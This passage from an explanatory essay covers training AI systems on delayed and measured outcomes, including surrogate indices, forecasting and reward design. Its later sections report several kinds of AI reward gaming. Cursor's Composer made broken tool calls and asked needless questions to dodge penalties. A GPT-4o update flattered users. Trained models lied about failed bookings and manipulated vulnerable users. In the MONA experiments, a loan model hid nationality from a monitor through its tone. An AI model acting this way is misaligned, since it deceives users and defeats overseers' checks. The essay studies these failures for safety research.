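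In principle, the breakdowns' large negative advantages should eventually discourage long outputs, but with only 16 continuations per update, that effect had little chance to average out. Bansal and colleagues offer the penalty only as a plausible explanation, because the two schemes differed in other ways and the last two dollar-based updates started from earlier mornings.

### An unseen business

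The researchers had kept one business out of all training and development. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen each ran it for 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter that the model withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with every account protected from the start | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
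| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model more consistent but barely changed its ability to detect hidden demand. In its worst quarter, the untrained model treated one normal onion order after a short delivery as evidence that protection was a waste of money. It issued 31 commands to withdraw protection over two days, left customers 441 kilograms short and lost $13,913.

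The gain in profit is uncertain. It was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so a 95 percent interval runs from about −$800 to +$3,800. On the business used for development, the trained version came out $1,203 ahead, but only because one of the untrained version's quarters wasn't completed and counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the untrained version earned $859 more.

Most of the improvement during development came from better instructions. On the development business, rewriting the prompt took the untrained model from an average loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly by preventing breakdowns. One new instruction was to protect every account from the first day, a rule the researchers had worked out from the records of other businesses. Because they had already connected short deliveries to lost customers, the model didn't have to discover that link itself. Training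 helped it follow the rule more consistently.

Sticking to it was also expensive. On the unseen business, the trained model spent $11,868 a quarter at the local market, while GPT-6 Astra, which made a profit on that business, spent $4,190. About 90 percent of the trained model's spending there was on goods it could have bought earlier from a wholesaler on credit. Another instruction, to keep stock low enough to sell before its price dropped, probably contributed to this spending. Protecting customers is profitable only if the buyer also orders early enough that the protection is seldom needed.

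### What a simulator leaves out

All six businesses follow one set of rules for a produce wholesaler. The researchers based shopper demand and prices on public data, but they wrote the rule for how accounts react to short deliveries themselves. They began with 42 candidate tasks and kept 18, dropping those whose delayed effects were too small to matter in most of the businesses. Real businesses have many such small effects, and a buyer has to find out which ones to ignore.

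Fixed rules do have an advantage over a language model playing the other side. A supplier played by a language model can reward a buyer for promises that no real supplier would believe. *CEO-Bench* (2026), another simulated business, also uses fixed rules for this reason.

The measurements of what models noticed and attributed depend on what the models wrote down, and most companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. In 91 decisions, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote in their notebooks why they had held back an order, but the summaries of their reasoning never gave the reason. A model may therefore have linked deliveries to lost customers more often than the measured 21.4 percent.

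The training also avoided much of the delay. A continuation that starts on day 85 lasts five mornings, while customers take weeks to react in full. Late decisions to protect accounts could still raise the final score because it includes an estimate of the sales that will be lost over the next 28 days because customers are unhappy. The researchers could calculate that estimate because they had written the rule for how customers behave. A real wholesaler would have to predict those losses from early signs or wait to see them.

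## Learning when the outcome arrives late

A developer who trains an AI tutor on exam results must wait three months for them, and the delay causes errors as well as lost time. Failures that haven't happened yet can be counted as successes. By the time the grades arrive, the developer has probably replaced the version of the tutor that gave students the hints. The syllabus or the students may also have changed, so what worked last term may no longer work.

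### Failures that haven't happened yet

Suppose 20 percent of a coding assistant's repairs eventually fail, after 30 days on average. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a failure takes more than t days is e^(−t/30). The share of failures that are visible after 10 days is then

$$1 - e^{-10/30} \approx 0.28$$

A developer who checks on day 10 sees that about 6 percent of repairs (0.2 × 0.28) have failed. If the training software labels the rest as successes, it mislabels about 14 repairs in every 100.

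These errors can also make the better of two kinds of repair look worse. Suppose another kind of repair fails only 10 percent of the time, but after 5 days on average. By day 10, 8.6 percent of these repairs have failed, so they look worse than the first kind, which fails twice as often but later. Training on early labels therefore rewards an assistant for postponing failures as well as for preventing them.

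If the developer knows how long failures take, the overall rate is easy to correct, since 5.7 percent divided by 0.28 is 20 percent. But training also needs a label for each repair. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) addresses this problem for advertisers, whose customers may buy up to a month after seeing an ad. It adds a second model that predicts the delay, which helps to determine whether a customer who hasn't bought yet will buy later.

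Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, set out the formulas. Let p be the chance that a repair ever fails, and S(e) the chance that a failure takes longer than e days. If a repair has lasted e days, the chance that it will still fail is

$$P(\text{fails later} \mid \text{no failure by day } e) = \frac{p\,S(e)}{1 - p + p\,S(e)}$$

| Days without a failure | Chance that the repair will still fail |
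|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 30 | 8% |
| 90 | 1% |

The training software can then count a ten-day-old repair as 0.15 of a failure and 0.85 of a success. Since p is unknown at first, the algorithm guesses it, computes these fractions, uses them to estimate p again, and repeats. If the delays are known, an initial guess of 5.7 percent rises to 9.6 percent after one round and 12.3 percent after two, and eventually reaches 20 percent.

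The correction is only as accurate as the model of the delay. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays are often periodic rather than exponential, and that the pattern varies from case to case. They fitted a flexible curve to the delays instead, which predicted purchases better on real data. But no curve helps if the code runs only at the end of the month, because there are no failures to scale up before then. The tutor has the same problem, since all the exam results arrive on the same day.

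The developer also needs some old cases to estimate the delay. A visible failure rate of 5.7 percent on day 10 would also fit repairs that fail 37 percent of the time after 60 days on average. The timing of the early failures hardly helps, because 54 percent of them would fall in the first five days if the average delay were 30 days, and 52 percent if it were 60. Telling the two delays apart would take thousands of failures. The method also assumes that every failure eventually reaches the records. If users delete a program after a week, failures that would have appeared later are never recorded.

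Waiting 90 days would reveal 95 percent of the failures without any correction. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) explain that advertisers can't simply wait for accurate labels, because their systems would then have to learn from old data. Users' needs change, so commercial systems retrain frequently on recent data.

### Training a model on its predecessor's results

The policy gradient needs on-policy data, but outputs stop being on-policy after a single update. The coding company Cursor limits the problem by releasing new versions quickly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version of the company's autocomplete model and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle takes about five hours for Cursor's coding agent. At that five-hour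 pace, a developer would release more than 400 versions of an AI tutor between a hint and an exam 90 days later.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much lag training can tolerate before it becomes unstable. One copy of a model wrote answers while another trained on them, and the first received the second's new parameters only once every S updates. The largest learning rate (the size of each update) that kept training stable was roughly proportional to 1/S. This makes sense because how far apart the two copies' parameters get depends on both the number of updates and their size.

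Above that limit, reward could rise for a long time and then collapse. When halving the learning rate didn't make a run stable, it roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A developer who lowers the rate and sees reward improve for longer may therefore only have postponed the collapse. The experiments used fairly small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and GRPO without any correction for old data.

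Old data can still be useful. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the instability to updates that begin with a token that had a negative advantage and that the current model is already unlikely to produce. Most of the damage comes from training on the text after that token. A developer can also reweight old outputs, as with old logs, but *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that large weights make the updates noisier here too.

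Reweighting doesn't fix another error, which *COPC* (2026) calls advantage staleness. An output's advantage depends on what the old model did afterwards. Suppose the old tutor followed every hint with the full answer a minute later. The hint would have made little difference to exam results, so it would get little credit. A new tutor might leave students time to use the hint, but the hint would still get little credit, because reweighting only corrects for how often each tutor gives hints.

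The correction in *COPC* still improved training when the data were 64 updates old. At one update every five hours, that is 13 days. A developer could avoid training on data from earlier versions of a tutor by keeping the same version for a whole term and updating it once the grades are in. But with an exam every three months, the 26 rounds of results that the feedback-conditional tutor needed would take six and a half years.

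### Results from conditions that no longer hold

Even correct labels for the right model can be out of date. In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) had a small language model predict whether automated test jobs on two public software projects would succeed, fail, be cancelled or end in some other way. The true result arrived when each job finished. One version of the system kept updating a small set of parameters as results came in, while another always used its original trained parameters. Both could look up completed cases.

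The version that kept learning did worse, with an average error of 0.181 compared with 0.127 for the version that didn't. Errors range from 0 for perfect predictions to 1 for confident wrong ones. On the larger project, the learning version's error on failed jobs fell from 0.94 to 0.76, but its error on successful jobs rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A mixture of four simple statistical predictors had an average error of 0.102, so the task was predictable enough to learn.

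Zou and Donz note that the jobs whose results are arriving can differ from the jobs that are starting, for example because quick jobs finish before slow ones. This difference may explain part of the harm, but some updates failed to reduce the error even on the results they were based on, so the learning procedure also contributed.

### Early indicators

A developer who trusts the world model could avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. The developer could also use a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome. For the tutor, this could be a quiz that students take without help two weeks after the lesson.

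Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several indicators. They use two sets of data. In the tutor's case, one is a current experiment that records who got hints and what happened in the first two weeks. The other is last year's records, which contain the same early measurements and the exam scores, but needn't show who got hints. The surrogate index is the exam score that last year's records predict from the early measurements s and the student's earlier characteristics x:

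$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\right]$$

The estimated effect of hints is the average index of students who got hints minus that of students who got answers. Suppose that last year each extra quiz point was associated with 0.5 more exam points, and each extra problem a student attempted alone per week was associated with 2 more. If hints raise quiz scores by 4 points and lead students to attempt half a problem more alone each week, the predicted gain is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 exam points.

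This estimate is correct under three conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: the hints in the experiment were assigned at random, or at random among students with the same characteristics.
- Surrogacy: among students with the same early measurements and characteristics, the exam score doesn't depend on whether they got hints.
- Comparability: the early measurements predict exam scores in the same way this year as last year.

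Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. A new syllabus could break comparability. Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend, and the two datasets can't test it because neither contains both the hints and the exam scores. It fails if hints help in a way that the quiz doesn't measure, such as by making students more persistent.

It can also fail even when the whole effect passes through the quiz, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Motivated students do better on both the quiz and the exam, so last year's records overstate how much exam scores rise when a hint, rather than motivation, adds a point to the quiz score.

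Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training program in California that had nine years of results. They hid the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, using three other sites to learn the relationship. The predicted effect on employment was close to the measured one, and its standard error was 35 percent smaller, a gain in precision equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants.

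The index gains precision because it leaves out later events that the early measurements don't predict. But the smaller standard error doesn't account for the possibility that surrogacy fails. Researchers also had to wait nine years to learn that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have passed such tests, so that people evaluating similar programs later don't have to wait.

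### When the indicator improves and the outcome worsens

Suppose the developer uses homework marks as the only indicator. Full answers raise homework marks by 8 points, and last year each homework point was associated with half an exam point, so the index predicts a gain of 4 points on the exam. But part of last year's relationship was due to motivation, and an extra homework point raises the exam score by only a quarter of a point. The students also practice less, which lowers their exam scores by 6 points. The net change is 0.25 × 8 − 6 = −4 points. Statisticians use the term surrogate paradox for cases where a treatment improves an indicator that is positively related to the outcome, but makes the outcome worse.

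An unaided quiz would probably have revealed the missing practice. Athey and colleagues recommend using several indicators partly because one can reveal what another misses. In their example, a misleading ad gets many clicks but no purchases, and the time people spend on the site afterwards helps show that the ad is misleading.

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The typical task was to predict, from seven days of data, how a change to a recommendation algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign over time. They also found it hard to beat the simplest indicator, the short-term value of the same measure.

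Netflix's tests are the best evidence for this view. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that decisions based on an index of early data agreed with decisions based on two months of data about 95 percent of the time. But a rule that never found an effect would have agreed about 79 percent of the time, because that share of the two-month results showed no significant effect. The index identified 65 percent of the changes that had a significant benefit after two months, and the two-month data supported 79 percent of the changes chosen using the index.

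The known reversals include several changes to the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook turned off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity by most measures after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
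| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

Switching a tutor from answers to hints is more like these changes than like a typical Netflix test, because it makes the product less convenient now for a later benefit. Sigerson and colleagues say chatbots may face a similar problem when developers change the model or its instructions. The platforms' long-term measures also mostly record whether people keep using the product, but students might stop using a good tutor because they no longer need it.

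An index that worked for one kind of change may fail for another. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, then sends everybody a notification on day 7. The notification may raise activity on day 7 without raising it on day 60. Participants preferred indices learned from long experiments to ones learned from ordinary records, but few companies have run enough long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment."

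### Updating the prediction as evidence arrives

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) predicts a recommender's final reward from everything observed so far and revises the prediction as more data arrives, so the recommender doesn't have to rely on a single early date. A tutor could likewise predict a student's exam result and revise the prediction after each quiz and homework assignment.

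*Impatient Bandits* tested this method with data from Spotify, where the algorithm had to find out which of 200 podcast shows would satisfy listeners over the long term. The measure was regret, the reward lost by not recommending the best shows from the start. The paper reports that over the first 60 rounds of decisions, the method had much less regret than one that waited for the full reward, and only slightly more than an idealized benchmark.

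Some recommenders use satisfaction questionnaires instead. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a video recommender on the few questionnaires that users answered, and both satisfaction and watch time rose in live tests. The paper presents this as sustained value for users, but a questionnaire about videos is closer to an immediate rating than to a long-term outcome.

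### Training on events that have already happened

For some tasks, the world has already done the waiting. Last year's elections and court cases have known results, and a model that hasn't seen those results can practice forecasting them today. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events after that date.
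2. The predictor, the model being trained, received only articles from before the cutoff. It reasoned about the question and gave a probability. All the events came after the period covered by its original training data, so it couldn't simply remember the answers.
3. A separate model, the resolver, read later articles and determined whether the event had happened. It never saw the predictions, and training didn't change it.
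4. The predictor made four forecasts for each question. GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, rewarded those that scored above the group's average.

The reward was the log score. If the predictor gives the event a probability p, the reward is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent:

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
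|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

The honest forecast has the highest average reward for any true chance q, because the average reward, q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), is highest when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Many natural rewards lack it. If the reward were the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the average in this example would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and training would push the forecast toward 100 percent.

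Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. All the test forecasts were for later dates than the training forecasts. Lower is better for both the Brier score and calibration error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies, as when events given an 80 percent chance happen only 60 percent of the time.

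| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times the size | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

This is a large improvement from a low starting point. The untrained model was hardly better than a forecaster who always answers 50 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the gain may come from learning how often such questions resolve as yes. If a quarter of them did, a forecaster who always answered 25 percent would score 0.188. Turtel and colleagues don't report comparing their model with this kind of forecaster. They have a commercial interest in the result because they work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data, but they have published the data and the trained model.

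### Why advice is harder than forecasting

Practice forecasts can't affect events that have already happened, so, as with the weather, the developer doesn't need to work out what a forecast caused. If a court ruled for the plaintiff, the developer can calculate the score for a forecast of 50, 70 or 90 percent. The developer can therefore use one ruling to score all four forecasts in a group, as well as forecasts by next year's model, so replacing the model is no longer a problem.

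None of this applies to advice. If the tutor writes four replies, the developer can use the student's grade to score only the one the student received. The developer also can't use that grade to score a new tutor's reply to the same student. The developer must either find new students and wait for their grades, or reweight the old records and accept the problems that come with reweighting.

A developer could still train a forecaster on old lessons and have it predict the grade after each possible reply, but confounding would distort its predictions, just as it distorts a world model's. Hiding later information from the forecaster doesn't help, because the confounding was already present when the tutor replied.

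Even when replies are randomized, the log score rewards a forecaster little for learning the effect of advice. In the earlier example, 60 percent of students pass after a hint and 55 percent after a full answer, with half the students getting each. A forecaster that ignores the reply and always predicts 57.5 percent has an average log score only 0.0013 worse than one that predicts both rates correctly. Training on news events improved Qwen3-32B's log score on the Metaculus questions by 0.147, more than a hundred times as much. A model could therefore get much better at forecasting exam results by learning which students are strong, and still be useless for choosing between a hint and an answer.

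## When the outcome measure becomes the target

A developer who trains an AI tutor on its students' average exam grade rewards it for teaching algebra, but also for driving the weakest students to drop the course. Randomizing the tutor's replies doesn't prevent this, because a trial would correctly show that discouraging the weakest students raises the average.

The worry is that training on consequences will sometimes teach a system to improve its measured outcomes instead of helping people. It rests on three claims. First, training makes an output more common if it raises the measured outcome, whether or not it helps anyone. Second, most measured outcomes reach the developer through people and recording systems, and a system's outputs can influence both. Third, influencing them is sometimes easier than helping.

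### What training makes more common

The claim about training has the most support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors spread during reinforcement learning with the replicator equation from population genetics:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, p\,\bar{A}$$

Here p is the share of outputs that show a behavior, Ā is the average advantage of those outputs, and κη is a constant that reflects how fast a given training setup learns. The developers fitted the constant to one training run and compared the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. The equation accurately predicted how much a change in the reward would suppress an unwanted behavior, such as needless formatting.

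The equation implies that being rare does little to stop a trick from spreading. If a trick's advantage exceeds that of every other output by a constant amount, its odds grow by the same factor with every batch. A trick that starts in 1 output in 10,000 therefore needs only about twice as long to reach half of all outputs as one that starts in 1 in 100. But a trick that the model never produces can't spread, and one that the reward penalizes dies out.

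*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes, including a flawed proxy measure and a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Which measures a system can influence

The claim about people and records holds for most outcomes, but more strongly for some than for others. AlphaZero couldn't change who had won a game of Go. A tutor can't alter grades that an outside board awards, although it can affect who sits the exam.

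| Measure | Who produces the record | A way to raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The user | Agree with the user |
| Code edit still in place | The user, who keeps or removes it | Make only small, safe edits |
| Average exam grade | The exam board | Persuade weak students to leave |
| Patient reports feeling better | The patient | Persuade the patient that the treatment worked |

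Whether it is easier to influence a rater than to help them depends on the task. Suppose flattery earns a good rating 70 percent of the time on all questions, while an honest attempt earns one 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 40 percent on hard ones. Training will favor honest attempts at easy questions and flattery on hard ones. A developer who checks mostly easy questions will see little of the flattery.

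### A coding model trained on its users

In March 2026 Cursor described how it trains Composer, its coding agent, on the behavior of the people who use it. Jackson and colleagues explain that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than it can simulate the programmer, so training on real users removes a source of error. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to catch serious declines, and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit.

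In a randomized comparison, edits from the newly trained version stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before replies fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error. If the gain is relative and 80 percent of edits stayed before, about 82 percent would have stayed afterwards. The shorter delay may explain some of the drop in complaints, and more cautious edits could explain some of the increase in how often edits stayed.

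Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer could learn to make broken calls without any update rewarding them. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20 percent of the time. A valid call then gets an average reward of −0.6, while a broken call leads to no update. Unless the baseline accounts for the task's difficulty, training makes valid calls less likely on that task and broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

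The second trick was harder to recognize because it resembled good behavior. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward function never discouraged further questions, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

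In both cases, Composer kept likely failures out of the record. An AI tutor trained on exam grades could do the same by sending its weakest students to a human teacher whose students' grades the developer doesn't collect.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw to fix.

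The part about the reward is true by definition, but it doesn't show that any actual reward meets the condition. Cursor's rewards failed to meet it at least twice. Jackson and colleagues credit Cursor's monitoring, rather than users' complaints, with catching the problem with clarifying questions. The monitoring worked because Cursor was tracking how often Composer made edits. A trick that changed none of the tracked numbers would not produce a bug report.

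Users provide a real check when they notice a failure soon and react in a way that lowers the reward. A programmer whose code won't run does both. But if a new login page has a security hole, the programmer may keep the edit for months, long after training has rewarded Composer for it. Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for failures users notice quickly and weakest for those that surface later, which training on later consequences was supposed to catch.

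There are also failures that users enjoy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining this behavior.

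Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small randomized comparison seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call." By Sunday, April 27, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

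So users' feedback helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. That gives Cursor's claim some support, although users exposed the problem only after the update had reached the whole public. The case doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed its handling of memory and newer data at the same time. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A thumbs-up is an immediate rating, so the episode supports looking at later outcomes. It also shows how easily a measure that depends on a person's approval can change what a model says to that person.

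### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already reported a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage harmful habits in people who had come for support.

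Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognize those users and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A policy can treat each situation differently, so if users' messages reveal who is vulnerable, training can raise the model's ratings from those users without lowering its ratings from the others. The overall average hardly shows the manipulation, because raising the ratings from 2 percent of users by a full point raises the average by only 0.02.

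The researchers also used another model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data, which helped in some cases, but in others the trained models became manipulative in subtler ways. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how many real people would have responded like this. The GPT-4o update made it much harder to dismiss the problem as an artifact of simulation.

A system can also change what people want, and better data can't settle which of their preferences to judge it by. Suppose a student begins the year wanting to solve problems alone. By that standard, a term of hints is worth 6 out of 10 and a term of full answers is worth 3. But a term of full answers leads the student to care more about speed, and by the student's new standard it is worth 8. A developer who trains on ratings at the end of term will favor full answers, 8 to 6. One who always uses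 the student's original preferences will favor hints, 6 to 3, but will also give a tutor no credit when a student who hated mathematics comes to love it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should optimize when it can alter a person's preferences. Every one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. Hindsight ratings don't avoid this problem, because RLHS corrects what people believe about an outcome but defines utility as if their preferences stayed fixed.

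### Changing the next batch of data

A model can affect which users stay, in addition to influencing the users themselves. If Composer's style annoys demanding programmers and they switch to another product, the remaining users may keep a larger share of its edits, which would raise the measure even though the edits are no better.

In 2020 Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named this kind of effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own future inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tests when learners exploit it. In the simplest test, an action lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step, so a learner trained to maximize only the immediate reward should never take it. But when the researchers added an outer process that compared several learners and copied the most successful, the learners sometimes did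 take it. The outer process selected for later rewards even though each learner's own training did not. Regularly swapping the learners between environments removed this behavior, because a learner no longer experienced the consequences of its own actions.

Companies run an outer process of this kind whenever they compare two versions of a model on live users and keep the winner. Even if Cursor computed each reward from a single edit, over many releases it could still favor versions that drive demanding users away. Tracking everyone assigned to each version, including those who left, would reveal at least part of that effect.

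Even a pure forecaster can influence its own results once people act on its forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the theory in *Performative Prediction*, also from 2020. Suppose a school tells teachers each student's predicted chance of passing, and they give more attention to students with better prospects. If the forecast is p, the true chance becomes

$$q = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

A forecast of 70 percent leads to a pass rate of 62 percent. The developer retrains on that result and forecasts 62 percent, which leads to 57 percent, and so on until the forecast and the pass rate both settle at 50 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable when it is the best forecast for the data it produces, as the 50 percent forecast is here. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the loss function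 is smooth and strongly convex.

A forecaster that took its own influence into account would not stay there.

| Forecast | Share who then pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The 50 percent forecast is exactly right on average, yet no other forecast has a larger squared error, because each student's result is as uncertain as it can be. Telling teachers that a student will certainly fail reduces the error as much as telling them that the student will certainly pass, even though the second forecast leads four times as many students to pass the exam.

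### Judging the steps instead of the result

One response is to reward good methods instead of results. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that people can trust a system built from steps they understand, while a system selected only for its results may learn to make the results look good.

Early experiments on mathematics gave this some support. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared rewarding correct final answers with rewarding correct steps. The two methods produced about the same number of correct answers, and rewarding final answers required less labeling. But models trained on answers alone more often reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for individual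 steps and another on final answers. When each picked the best of many attempted solutions to a problem, the model trained on steps picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the model trained on final answers.

A reader can check a step in mathematics without waiting for an outcome. The value of a tutor's hint depends on what the student does with it, so an overseer who judges the hint has to predict how the student will use it.

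Scoring each step isn't enough by itself, however. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to earlier ones, so a model can learn to use one step to make the next easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses each action to maximize

$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

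Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The sum excludes later rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. The system can still learn plans that take a long time to pay off, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

### Three ways to cheat in two steps or more

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which a model could cheat by coordinating several steps. They trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards for each step.

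In the first task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a higher reward than the version trained with MONA but did worse on thorough tests not used in training.

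The second task was to approve or reject loans without considering nationality. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

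The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the rewritten text called the debt-to-income ratio very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that hardly any income was left over. The monitor didn't penalize this. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities in the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA version's accuracy didn't change. The MONA version did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

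In the third task, an agent in a simple grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so the second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimized far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA did not.

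Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens if the overseer's approval depends on results. In the loan task, instead of using the overseer's forecast, they had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from the rewritten application and used the outcome as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone too.

### When to trust outcomes and when to trust forecasts

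Liang and colleagues use hindsight rating because they distrust the forecast a person makes at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot has supplied the evidence for it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA out of the opposite concern, that the observed outcome can't be trusted because the agent may have spent earlier steps arranging it.

MONA and hindsight feedback each fail on the other's example. If the customer in the television shop acts as MONA's overseer, the lie about 8K wins approval immediately, and nothing that happens later corrects it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. In the loan task, hindsight would make matters worse, because a rater who saw that the rewritten applications led to excellent decisions would reward the hidden signal.

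| | Hindsight rating | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What supplies the reward | A judgment made after the outcome | A forecast made before it |
| Failure it prevents | Outputs that look good and turn out badly | Plans that arrange a good-looking outcome |
| Failure it leaves | Influence on the outcome measure | Mistakes and deception that the overseer misses |

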